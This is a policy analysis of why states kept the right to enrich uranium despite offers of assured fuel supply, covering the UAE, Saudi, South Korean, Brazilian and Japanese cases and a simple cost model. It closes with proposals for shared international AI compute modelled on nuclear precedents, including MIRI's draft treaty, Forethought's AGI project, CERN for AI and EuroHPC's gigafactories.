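At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in September 2006, the chairman, Charles Curtis, concluded that a supply mechanism should not ask any country to give up or reduce its rights under the treaty. According to Ruchkin, potential customers afterwards told the IAEA and the proposing governments that few, if any, of them would surrender the right to develop peaceful technology, because they might need enrichment later even if they did not need it then. They did not want new obligations on the "have-nots" to upset a fragile treaty. Some also thought that export controls and safeguards already dealt with the problem, and that supply guarantees might imply otherwise.

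Yudin calls the response to these offers lukewarm. He says customers often saw the proposals as attempts to deny them technology, though he thinks this view was not always fair. All the proposals came from countries or companies that sold fuel services. He concludes that nobody could credibly make a guarantee conditional on customers giving up rights.

The suppliers soon backed down. In June 2007 the leaders of the G8, which included five of the six supplier governments, declared that any mechanism must be voluntary and compatible with Article IV. That month the IAEA's staff suggested that the criteria for releasing fuel should be the same for all states, whatever their plans for enrichment. In September sixteen governments signed GNEP's statement of principles, under which participants "would not give up any rights". The IAEA fuel bank later opened without the no-enrichment condition in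 NTI's original offer.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt Bush's ban either. In 2011 its members agreed that a country buying enrichment technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or, until then, an approved alternative such as a regional inspection system. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding. Under the guidelines, a buyer's eligibility depends on how well inspectors can check it, whereas under Bush's ban it would have depended on whether the buyer already owned a plant.

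Suppliers might have won more concessions by offering to take back used fuel. Yudin thought this would give customers a far stronger reason to rely on them, since every country with reactors has to put its waste somewhere. The IAEA experts considered leasing fuel on those terms and saw the supplier's domestic politics as the main obstacle, because few governments could persuade their voters to accept foreign waste. They thought voters would be easier to persuade if the customer renounced enrichment. Both sides would then have made a real concession, unlike in the 2006 offers.

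### The Emirati agreement

The clearest acceptance came in 2009, when the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in a bilateral agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before a country can import American reactors or nuclear fuel. American officials and members of Congress came to call the UAE's terms the "gold standard". The Arms Control Association defines it as a permanent renunciation, and many in Congress also include the Additional Protocol.

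The agreement opened the way to the Barakah power station, which the UAE built with South Korean help and which has four reactors with a combined capacity of about 5,600 megawatts. By the earlier worked example, a domestic plant able to fuel them would need a capacity of 700,000 SWU a year, which could produce about 130 significant quantities of HEU a year from natural uranium. The UAE would have had a good commercial justification for such a plant, so its promise not to enrich removed more potential latency than the same promise from a country without reactors.

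Under a clause in its agreement with Washington, the UAE may seek to revise its terms if a neighbour gets more generous ones, according to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Any amendment would need American agreement, but the clause still ties the UAE's renunciation of enrichment to how Washington treats others in the region.

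Menton counts only two of the 26 such agreements that the United States has in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, as meeting the gold standard. Most of the others require a partner to get Washington's consent before enriching American uranium, or uranium that it has used in American equipment. That is a much narrower control than renunciation, because a state could still enrich its own uranium in centrifuges it had developed itself.

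### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia refused the terms the UAE had accepted for more than a decade, and in 2026 Washington dropped them. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in July, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress in August. The agreement neither prohibits enrichment nor requires the Additional Protocol.

According to the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the agreement's text, the two countries will spend two years jointly studying enrichment and conversion before any enrichment can begin. Saudi Arabia could then enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consented in writing. Any plant that used American technology could enrich to 5%, or up to 20% after another study. President Trump nevertheless announced that there would be "no enrichment of material", and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he saw no near-term reason for it because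 the kingdom did not yet have a reactor.

The higher limit would shorten breakout time. If the operator leaves tails at 4.5%, making a significant quantity of 90% uranium from 20% material takes about 270 SWU, roughly a fifth of what it takes from reactor fuel. A plant sized for the two 1,400-megawatt reactors that Saudi Arabia plans could theoretically do that in about seven hours once its operators had adapted the cascades. Officials have reportedly discussed an American-built black-box plant, which would do more to protect the technology than to prevent a seizure of the plant.

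Inspectors would have less access than under the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement lets the IAEA visit sites involved in American cooperation at 24 hours' notice, but apparently not undeclared sites elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal has reported that, if the joint study rejects an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could start its own programme or find another supplier after ten years. The Arms Control Association thinks that a confidential side letter may contain this term. If so, the closest the deal comes to a renunciation of enrichment is a ten-year wait, after which the kingdom could build a plant not covered by the 24-hour inspections.

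In exchange, the United States obtained a preferred position for its nuclear companies. Trump also said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. In early December, Nour Eid wrote in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that she expected the agreement to take effect later that month, but that the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still obstruct it.

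Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, which ask for fewer assurances. Both might sell it reactors, but Menton notes that neither has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers. The threat to turn to them therefore gave Saudi Arabia more leverage over reactor sales than over enrichment.

The UAE will have grounds to invoke its clause if the Saudi agreement takes effect on these terms. The United States is also asking Iran to give up enrichment, which it no longer asks of Saudi Arabia. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the Saudi terms will make Tehran much less likely to agree. Iranian leaders have said for twenty years that the rules on enrichment depend on who a country's friends are, and they can cite the Saudi terms as a good example.

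### South Korea

South Korea has a better commercial case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia because it already runs a large fleet of reactors. Its current agreement with Washington contains no promise to give up enrichment and allows enrichment below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments approves. Seoul wants to replace the approval requirement with more freedom to decide for itself.

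President Lee Jae Myung raised the matter with Trump at a summit in October 2025, and formal talks opened in June 2026. The governments had planned a second round for July, but by 1 October they had not set a date, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). The foreign ministry hoped that $200 billion of newly announced Korean investment in the United States would speed up the talks. A vice minister had told lawmakers that the investments were "closely linked to security matters".

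At the end of October an American official in Seoul saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but said that many issues remained, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. A day later a senior Korean official described the talks as on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). The Saudi deal had by then given Seoul a new argument. In July The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained that Washington was offering Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment while restricting an ally with an established nuclear industry.

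Washington's hesitation over South Korea is therefore about the terms of its consent, since it is not demanding that South Korea give up enrichment. South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines makes those terms more important. In September it told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for military uses other than explosives. Washington and Seoul have not settled who will supply the submarine fuel or how highly enriched it will be. If South Korea eventually made the fuel itself, some of the uranium from a national enrichment plant would lawfully leave normal inspection.

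## Why most states kept the option to enrich

Only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have accepted the American gold standard. Most other states with reactors buy their enriched uranium abroad and have never built an enrichment plant, but they won't promise never to build one. High costs can explain why a government doesn't build a plant, but not why it objects to giving up the right to build one it doesn't want.

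### Five explanations

Governments may have seen little value in the offers because fuel was already easy to buy. Cleary (2012) argues in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that most countries can buy ample fuel on the world market, so a multinational plant would bring them little commercial advantage. Yudin adds that supply interruptions have been rare and that buyers are wary of complicated, unproven arrangements. This explains well why governments were indifferent, but not why some objected or why a few states built plants anyway.

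Other governments doubt that sellers will keep supplying them. Sina Azodi, who studies Iran's nuclear programme, told the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that experience had convinced Iranians that outsiders would not give them fuel. The Eurodif dispute is weaker evidence for this than Iranian officials claim, but governments act on what they believe. Even friendly governments may be unable to guarantee supply. Timbie's *Preventing the Spread of Enrichment and Reprocessing* points out that most supplier governments cannot make unqualified promises for the decades a reactor runs, because national laws and international agreements control their exports.

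Many governments objected to the terms of the offers. South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned against creating "another kind of cartel" in a speech that Yudin quotes. Timbie lists South Africa, Brazil and Argentina among the IAEA board members that opposed the six-supplier offer. The United States made this complaint easier by granting exceptions to its rules. Most partners need American consent each time they reprocess American-supplied fuel, but NTI notes that Washington gave "blanket consent" to Euratom, Japan and India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

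Shared ownership could cause the same resentment. In the mid-1970s the Ford administration told Iran that it would look favorably on a reprocessing plant there if other countries took part. Iranian negotiators rejected the idea in Vienna in October 1975. Cleary writes that Richard Helms, the American ambassador, reported that the Iranians resented it as a device for imposing international control and thought it ridiculous in a region whose states had so few close ties. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger defended multinational plants in public but called the idea a "fraud" in private. He feared that if Iran expelled a foreign partner, the partner's government might keep quiet to protect its other interests.

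Some states wanted to sell enrichment themselves. Brazil has large uranium reserves and hoped to export enrichment to a growing market, according to Goldemberg's *Is Brazil Setting a Bad Example in Enriching Uranium?* (2007). Yudin describes a related motive, "entitlement", in which some customers want a part in ownership, decisions and profits as well as the fuel. But enrichment is a hard business to enter. Timbie puts the start-up cost of a new plant at more than $1 billion, and Nuclear Engineering International observes that a single plant can supply a significant part of world demand, which concentrates production in a few places.

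States may also have valued latency for its own sake. Timbie thinks that some countries with new nuclear plans want the "deterrent" that comes with a fuel cycle, or want to keep pace with a rival such as Iran. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 22 of the 31 states that built enrichment or reprocessing plants did so at least partly for military purposes. Fuhrmann and Tkach also linked latency with a nearly 40% lower risk of military disputes, though they warn that this is a correlation. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* gives the example of Iran, whose closeness to a bomb seemed to make President Biden more cautious. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran twice, so a rival's fear of latency can also lead to war.

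Assured supply addresses only some of these motives. A joint study by the US National Academy of Sciences and its Russian counterpart describes the purpose of such schemes as eliminating "one motive" for enrichment. How much that achieves depends on how strong the other motives are.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a state compares the yearly cost of buying enrichment with the yearly cost of running its own plant. It buys abroad if

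S > q × L + H

Here S is the yearly saving from buying abroad, q is the yearly chance that suppliers cut the state off for political reasons, and L is the loss from a cut-off. H is the yearly dollar value the government places on latency. The rule assumes that a national plant removes all risk of a cut-off, which is true only if the state also has uranium.

In an illustrative case, a state has one reactor that needs 125,000 SWU a year. Enriching at home would cost $70 more per SWU than buying abroad, so buying abroad saves $8.75 million a year. The chance that foreign supply is cut off is 1% a year, and a cut-off would cost the state $400 million, roughly the extra cost of replacing a year's output from a 1,000-megawatt reactor with electricity that costs five cents more per kilowatt-hour. The expected loss is therefore $4 million a year.

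Without a fuel bank, this state buys abroad if it values latency at less than $4.75 million a year. A perfect bank, which would prevent the whole loss, raises that limit to $8.75 million. The bank therefore changes the decision only for states that value latency between those two amounts. A government that places no value on latency buys abroad with or without the bank, and one that values it at $20 million a year builds a plant either way.

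| Illustrative case, one reactor | Yearly saving from buying abroad | Expected yearly loss | Buys abroad without a bank if latency is worth less than | Buys abroad with a perfect bank if latency is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $8.75 million | $4 million | $4.75 million | $8.75 million |
| Cut-off five times as likely | $8.75 million | $20 million | Builds even if latency is worth nothing | $8.75 million |
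| National plant only $30 dearer per SWU | $3.75 million | $4 million | Builds even if latency is worth nothing | $3.75 million |

The band is as wide as the expected loss from a cut-off, so a fuel bank matters most to a state that thinks a cut-off is likely. In the example, a state that put the chance of a cut-off above about 2.2% a year would build an enrichment plant even if it placed no value on latency. But such a state is probably in a dispute with its suppliers, and it may doubt that their governments would let the IAEA release the uranium. The dispute may also involve the inspections the state needs to qualify for the bank.

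The $70 gap between a small plant's cost per SWU and the market price is plausible, but it varies widely. WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* reports a market price for enrichment of $190 per SWU in January 2025, up from $56 three years earlier. Adding $70 to the earlier price gives $126, close to a late-2000s estimate of $125 for a Brazilian plant able to fuel three reactors. At a market price of $190, a plant producing at $126 would be $64 per SWU cheaper, and a state with one reactor would save $8 million a year by owning it.

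This helps to explain why states with no plans to enrich still refused to renounce enrichment. A supply guarantee could have spared the state in the example an expected loss of at most $4 million a year. In return, the state would have given up the option to build an enrichment plant if prices, suppliers or neighbours changed. The value of that option is reduced because a plant takes years to build, and prices may have fallen again by the time it opens. But states lost nothing by keeping the right to enrich, because they could still buy fuel on the market.

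The model's main weakness is that the value H can't be measured directly, so anyone can explain a state's decision to build by assuming it valued latency highly. The model is therefore useful only where other evidence, such as official statements or internal papers, shows what a government wanted.

### Brazil's plant in reserve

Brazil had good reason to doubt its suppliers. Its orders for two planned reactors were among those Washington made conditional in 1974, and the next year it agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. Mahy, Weimar and colleagues (2008), in *Economic and Non-proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina*, trace both countries' programmes since the 1970s to a wish for self-sufficiency and assured fuel. They add that military rivalry between the two led to weapons-related work in the 1970s and 1980s, which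 both governments later ended. Brazil therefore had at least two of the five motives.

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, opened in 2006. The science minister, Sergio Rezende, said it would save the millions of dollars Brazil was paying URENCO. *Why is Brazil enriching uranium?* (Cabrera-Palmer and Rothwell, 2008) found that the plant was unlikely to compete on the world market, but that it would protect fuel supplies for the country's two reactors and leave Brazil the option to expand and compete after 2020.

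José Goldemberg, a physicist and former Brazilian science secretary, wrote in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that Brazil took a "dual approach", buying its fuel from URENCO and keeping its own plant as a "reserve" that it could expand if necessary. He wrote that this satisfied national pride and guaranteed supply at small expense.

The model as stated allows only two choices, buying all enrichment or producing all of it, and Brazil did neither. Suppose the state in the example built a plant one-tenth the size, with a capacity of 12,500 SWU a year. At the same $70 gap per SWU, it would cost $875,000 a year more than buying, though a plant that small would probably have higher unit costs. In principle, it could still make two significant quantities of HEU a year, and its staff would learn how to run cascades. The state would keep most of its latency at a fraction of the full-size plant's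 cost, and a fuel bank would give it little reason to close the smaller one.

Goldemberg predicted that an IAEA fuel bank would keep Brazil's enrichment small by making a larger plant unnecessary. The bank opened in 2019, and in the early 2020s Brazil's plant at Resende still could not fuel the smaller of the country's two reactors by itself. But low demand is enough to explain the plant's size, since Brazil has not built the seven further reactors it was considering in 2008. Resende had also been growing slowly for years before the bank existed.

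### Japan's two motives

Japan's enrichment plant at Rokkasho, which started in 1992, reached a capacity of about 1 million SWU a year. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan had about 47,000 megawatts of reactors, which needed nearly 6 million SWU a year by the earlier worked example. Rokkasho could have met less than a fifth of that need, so most Japanese reactors would still have run out of fuel if foreign suppliers had stopped selling. The plant's capacity was more than enough for latency, since it could have supplied the enrichment for about 190 significant quantities a year.

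The best-known archival evidence of a latency motive is a 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper, which Mainichi Shimbun published in 1994. It recommended that Japan not possess nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical capacity to make them. The paper came from an internal planning group, was not a cabinet decision, and predates the Rokkasho plant by more than 20 years. It shows that officials had thought of the nuclear industry as a hedge, but not that Japan built the plant for that reason.

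Japanese governments have given a different reason, their country's dependence on imported energy. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, summarises research by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, who found that large oil consumers and states with a nuclear-armed rival were both more likely to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. Japan imports nearly all its oil and has China as a neighbour, so both findings fit it, and the statistics don't settle whether energy or security explains its choice.

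A country can also build a small plant because it intends to build a large one later. Japan's industry planned to expand Rokkasho, and with 50 reactors, Japan could reasonably expect a full-size plant to approach foreign costs. On this reading, Japan wanted to enter the enrichment business and lower its risk, and latency was a by-product that some officials valued.

### South Korea and the cost of defying Washington

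South Korea is the hardest case for the model. Its reactors need roughly 3 million SWU a year, and a plant of that size would have close to two-thirds of Gronau's capacity, so it should gain most of the economies of scale. With a 1% chance of a cut-off, the expected loss is $32 per SWU needed, or $96 million a year. If a Korean plant's enrichment cost $20 more per SWU than the market price, buying abroad would save only $60 million a year, so the model favours building the plant. The IAEA's bank holds 90 tonnes, which could run four or five of the reactors for a year. That would cut the expected loss to about $78 million, which is still more than the saving from buying abroad.

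The model therefore predicts that South Korea would have built a plant even if it placed no value on latency. But South Korea has no uranium mine, enrichment plant or reprocessing plant, according to PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, a Russian survey of possible nuclear-weapon states.

The model leaves out what a state loses by angering its protector. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including security ties, and Seoul cancelled it in early 1976. Cleary, who studied this episode alongside those in Iran, Brazil and Pakistan, concludes that governments are most likely to forgo enrichment and reprocessing if they consider their ties with Washington vital and believe that a plant would threaten those ties.

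In the formula, this adds a term P for the yearly cost of defying the main ally or supplier, so that a state buys abroad if

S + P > q × L + H

For South Korea, P only has to exceed $36 million a year plus whatever value Seoul places on latency. The American alliance, which stations about 28,000 troops in the country, is presumably worth far more than that. P was close to zero for Japan because Washington had accepted its fuel cycle. For the Emirates, P includes the access they gained to American cooperation for their reactors. A fuel bank affects only q × L.

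South Korea also gave up enrichment formally, for reasons unrelated to fuel. In a joint declaration that took effect in 1992, both Koreas promised not to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched tiny amounts of uranium with lasers without telling the IAEA. The government disclosed the experiments in 2004 and said it had not authorised them.

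Seoul's present request has several motives. President Lee says that South Korea has no plans to develop nuclear weapons, and the supply argument has grown stronger since the United States passed its ban on Russian enriched uranium. The planned submarines add a military use other than bombs, and the Saudi agreement has strengthened the complaint about unequal treatment. Latency could still be a motive, and a government with that motive would be unlikely to announce it during talks with Washington. If Washington consents to a plant, P falls to almost zero and the other terms favour building one.

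### The same cases, side by side

| Explanation | Brazil | Japan | South Korea | Reactor states with no plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market already worked | Fits its purchases from URENCO, but not Resende | Does not explain Rokkasho | Fits its record as a buyer | Fits well |
| Suppliers could not be trusted | Fits; Washington made its orders conditional in 1974 | Fits in part; Rokkasho could not have replaced imports | Stronger since the ban on Russian uranium | Weak; they bought from the same suppliers |
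| The offers were unequal | Explains its votes at the IAEA | Weak; it had American consent | Fits its current complaint | Explains refusals to renounce, not the absence of plants |
| States wanted the business | A hope that Resende has not fulfilled | Plausible for the planned expansion | Plausible at its size | Weak |
| Latency was worth keeping | Fits the 1970s and 1980s | Some support in the 1969 paper | Fits the 1970s; unproven now | Little sign of it |

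The explanations mostly apply to different decisions. The market explains why governments did not join or build enrichment plants, and unequal treatment explains why they would not sign away the option to enrich. Distrust and latency best explain the plants that exist. Officials also hoped to export enriched uranium, but neither Brazil nor Japan has become a significant exporter.

South Korea had most of these motives, and more demand for enriched uranium than Brazil, but did not build an enrichment plant. The main difference was that it depended on a government that objected.

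### Buyers who never wanted a plant

Supporters of multinational supply could point to the many countries that have power reactors but no enrichment plants. By Yudin's count, 30 countries operated power reactors in September 2008, and seven of them had nuclear weapons. Seventeen of the other 23 had never run an enrichment plant. The exceptions were Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Africa.

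Few of the 17 states refrained from enriching because of a shared plant. Canada and Romania use reactors that burn natural uranium, so they needed no enrichment. Armenia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Ukraine inherited Soviet-designed reactors and a Russian fuel supply. Belgium and Spain held lasting shares in Eurodif. Finland, Mexico, Slovenia, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland bought enrichment under ordinary contracts. Armenia and Ukraine joined the Angarsk centre only after running reactors for decades without enriching, and the IAEA bank came later still.

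Comparing members of a supply scheme with non-members makes the scheme look more effective than it is, because the states that join are mostly those that had little wish to enrich. Selection bias can also make schemes look less effective. Iran has received more offers of shared enrichment than any other country because other governments feared its intentions, and its refusals make such offers look less effective than they might be elsewhere.

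A better test is a state that wanted its own plant but changed its mind after being offered multinational supply. Iran under the shah comes closest. According to the Stimson Center, he wanted to make his own fuel, but Washington persuaded him to import it, and he then bought a share in Eurodif. But he refused to give up reprocessing in the same years, and the Islamic Republic later reversed his choice on enrichment.

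Multinational supply may deserve some indirect credit, because URENCO and Eurodif helped end the American and Soviet monopoly and gave buyers a choice of suppliers. The number of sellers mattered more here than joint ownership, since a British or French national plant selling on the same terms would have helped buyers about as much.

Timbie named about 25 states and regional groups that were considering nuclear power in the late 2000s. Of these, Belarus and the Emirates have since opened nuclear power stations, and Turkey and Egypt have started building them. None of the four has built an enrichment plant. Belarus, Turkey and Egypt ordered Russian reactors for which Russia also supplies the fuel, and the Emirates renounced enrichment in its agreement with the United States. In all four cases the fuel came with the reactor or through an ordinary supplier, and the IAEA's reserve was at most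 a distant backup.

### What the statistics can test

McKinney's thesis is one of the few statistical studies of why states first acquire enrichment or reprocessing. She used up to 6,701 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2000 to test whether a neighbour's nuclear programme makes a state more likely to start one. In many of her models, states with a nuclear-armed neighbour were more likely to acquire latency, and the link was statistically significant. Having a neighbour with a commercial-scale plant also seemed to raise the chance, but that result fell just short of significance.

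Her models control for factors such as a state's military power, wealth, rivalries, openness to trade and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They do not include fuel assurances, and could hardly have done so, because the data end before any of the present reserves existed. The outcome is also rare, and the studies combine enrichment with reprocessing, so a large effect of fuel assurances on enrichment would be hard to detect in such data, and a small one impossible.

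Evidence on supplier pressure comes mainly from case studies. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons examines what happened after India's 1974 explosion, when most big suppliers made nuclear help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. She finds that offering technology was an effective way to bring states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining the treaty is a smaller concession than renouncing enrichment, which the treaty allows. But her result fits the Emirati agreement, in which a state that wanted reactors accepted a strict condition.

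Cleary is less optimistic about pressure. He found that Washington often put other interests ahead of non-proliferation when they conflicted. In the talks with the shah, American officials worried about losing an ally and $6.8 billion in reactor sales, and feared that strict terms would send him to less scrupulous suppliers. In the model, P is large only if the other government believes Washington would carry out its threat.

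### Plants that closed

No state appears to have closed a working enrichment plant in exchange for assured fuel. McKinney notes that some states have shut their enrichment or reprocessing plants, a few of them more than once. They had other reasons. South Africa closed its weapons-grade plant in 1990 as it gave up its nuclear arsenal, and shut a larger commercial plant in 1995 because it could not compete. Argentina let its plant at Pilcaniyeu lapse and decided in 2006 to revive it. Reprocessing has a similar history. According to Pochon, Germany abandoned it because of anti-nuclear feeling, and cost is the main reason only France has adopted it at scale.

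Iran is the clearest test of trading enrichment for assured fuel and other benefits. It suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in early 2006. Timbie writes that the Europeans offered assured fuel, the return of used fuel, and benefits well beyond these. He infers from Iran's refusal that it wanted more than energy. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a government that wanted only energy but distrusted the Europeans would also have refused.

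South Africa had already given up its bombs and had no enrichment plant left when the suppliers made their offers. It still became one of the strongest opponents of any condition that would have stopped it from building another plant.

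## Proposals and first steps towards shared international compute

Several proposals for governments to share AI computing start from the nuclear precedent. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) opens with Eisenhower's 1953 speech on atomic energy, and other writers want an agency like the IAEA to oversee AI. These proposals concentrate on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models.

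### Why chips are the point of control

Governments can find, count and withhold chips more easily than anything else that goes into AI, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training an advanced model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power in a large data centre. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas anyone who obtains a data set or a trained model can copy it. Regulators can also measure computing power, much as the enrichment industry measures its work in SWU. American export rules use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, make the machines that print their circuits, or manufacture them.

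A government that controls chips can see who is building advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Unlike enriched uranium, compute does not have to be delivered to the customer. A company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so the chips' owner, host and user may be three different parties.

### One project, or monitored sites

The 1946 plan would have given a single international agency ownership of every dangerous plant. The AI proposals closest to it copy its monopoly or its "red light", but leave the chips with companies or a group of states.

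In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, a cap on the size of training runs, and a ban on research leading towards superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything). Owners would have to gather their advanced chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A large undeclared cluster would then itself be a violation.

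Before MIRI's proposed treaty took effect, governments would locate data centres, including secret ones, trace smuggling routes and begin tracking chips. They would also fund research on built-in mechanisms that could report a chip's location and whether it is training a model or running a finished one. MIRI wants chip production to stay in a small group of countries, which would make tracking easier but also keep today's producers in charge of supply.

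In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate the founding agreement. The hardware would report its use directly to the agency, and members would write the agreed computation limits into national law. Export controls would restrict non-members' access to high-end chips, while members could get technical help with their own AI systems. A country without a chip industry would therefore have a strong reason to join but little say over the founding terms.

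In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed giving one organisation a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published the plan, with draft treaty text, as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the treaty would ban anyone else from training frontier models, the most capable ones.

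Members would vote in proportion to their shares, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide any vote that needed only a simple majority. MacAskill also wants to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, so members would divide control over the chips and the trained models. The American majority is in tension with that aim, but the United States would presumably not join without it.

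### Jointly owned laboratories

MacAskill took his ownership rules from Intelsat, which the United States and other mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar compare it with the two models people usually suggest, the wartime Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. They think Intelsat fits better because they expect AGI's main uses to be commercial.

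European proposals tend to follow CERN, which its member states fund and govern together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Member states would keep ultimate control. The first members would be the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, and countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later in lower tiers, without access to sensitive technology. The think tank's first report, issued under the name International Center for Future Generations, called for €30–35 billion over three years for computing.

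Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. They want a public centre founded by treaty and don't consider the EU's current projects a substitute, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, published by CESAER, an association of technical universities.

These plans bring together countries that already trust one another. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) instead propose that the two main rivals, the United States and China, jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Each government would give up its hope of winning the AI race alone, a goal Goldstein and Salib consider misguided.

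Another idea is to leave AGI to private companies, encourage investors from many countries to buy shares in them, and have governments set the rules for responsible development. Foreign governments already hold some shares in AI companies. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), from the Middle Eastern business news service EnterpriseAM. But when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, no Gulf investor held a stake of 5%, the level the company would have had to disclose. Stakes that small give an investor little say over how a company uses its chips.

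### Access in return for commitments

O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, has proposed the plan most similar to the fuel offers of 2004 to 2006. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate, partly through export controls, to stop non-members from undercutting those rules. Unlike Bush's 2004 proposal, O'Keefe's plan would also bind the suppliers.

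The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, asks for no such promise. It recommends that the United States help other countries build and use AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Supporters of fuel banks reasoned the same way.

In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for poorer countries. Governments and companies would contribute money or resources such as computing time, which researchers in countries without enough of their own could use to train and adapt models. Like the IAEA's fuel bank, the fund would rely on donations and would not require recipients to give up developing their own capacity, but it would serve countries that have never had an adequate supply.

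| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Who hosts them | Who controls their use | Who uses them | What members give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Present owners | Member states, at monitored sites | Owners, within limits that inspectors check | Present owners | Large training runs and some research |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Companies | Their home countries | National regulators and an international agency | Companies | Computation above an agreed limit |
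| Forethought's AGI project | The project's shareholders | Founding countries | Members, voting by share | The project and its customers | Frontier training outside the project |
| CERN for AI | A European joint undertaking | Member states | Member governments | Mainly researchers | Chiefly money |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Companies | Member countries | National regulators | Companies, which would share some benefits | Unregulated frontier AI and free export of chips |
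| UN global fund | Donors or the fund | Mostly donor countries | The fund | Researchers in poorer countries | Nothing |

### Europe's shared computers

As of late 2026, no shared or supervised computing arrangement gives anyone access in return for limiting their AI development. Europe's programme is instead meant to help Europeans train more advanced models.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and participating countries jointly fund, has deployed 12 supercomputers (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for time on them. EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which offer free support to start-ups and smaller firms. The Centre for Future Generations recommends EuroHPC's legal form for a CERN for AI.

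In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run them, while EuroHPC and 18 member states buy computing time for users in Europe. Most governments will therefore be customers, although Spain has joined a bidding consortium. A group led by the telecoms company Telia would spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

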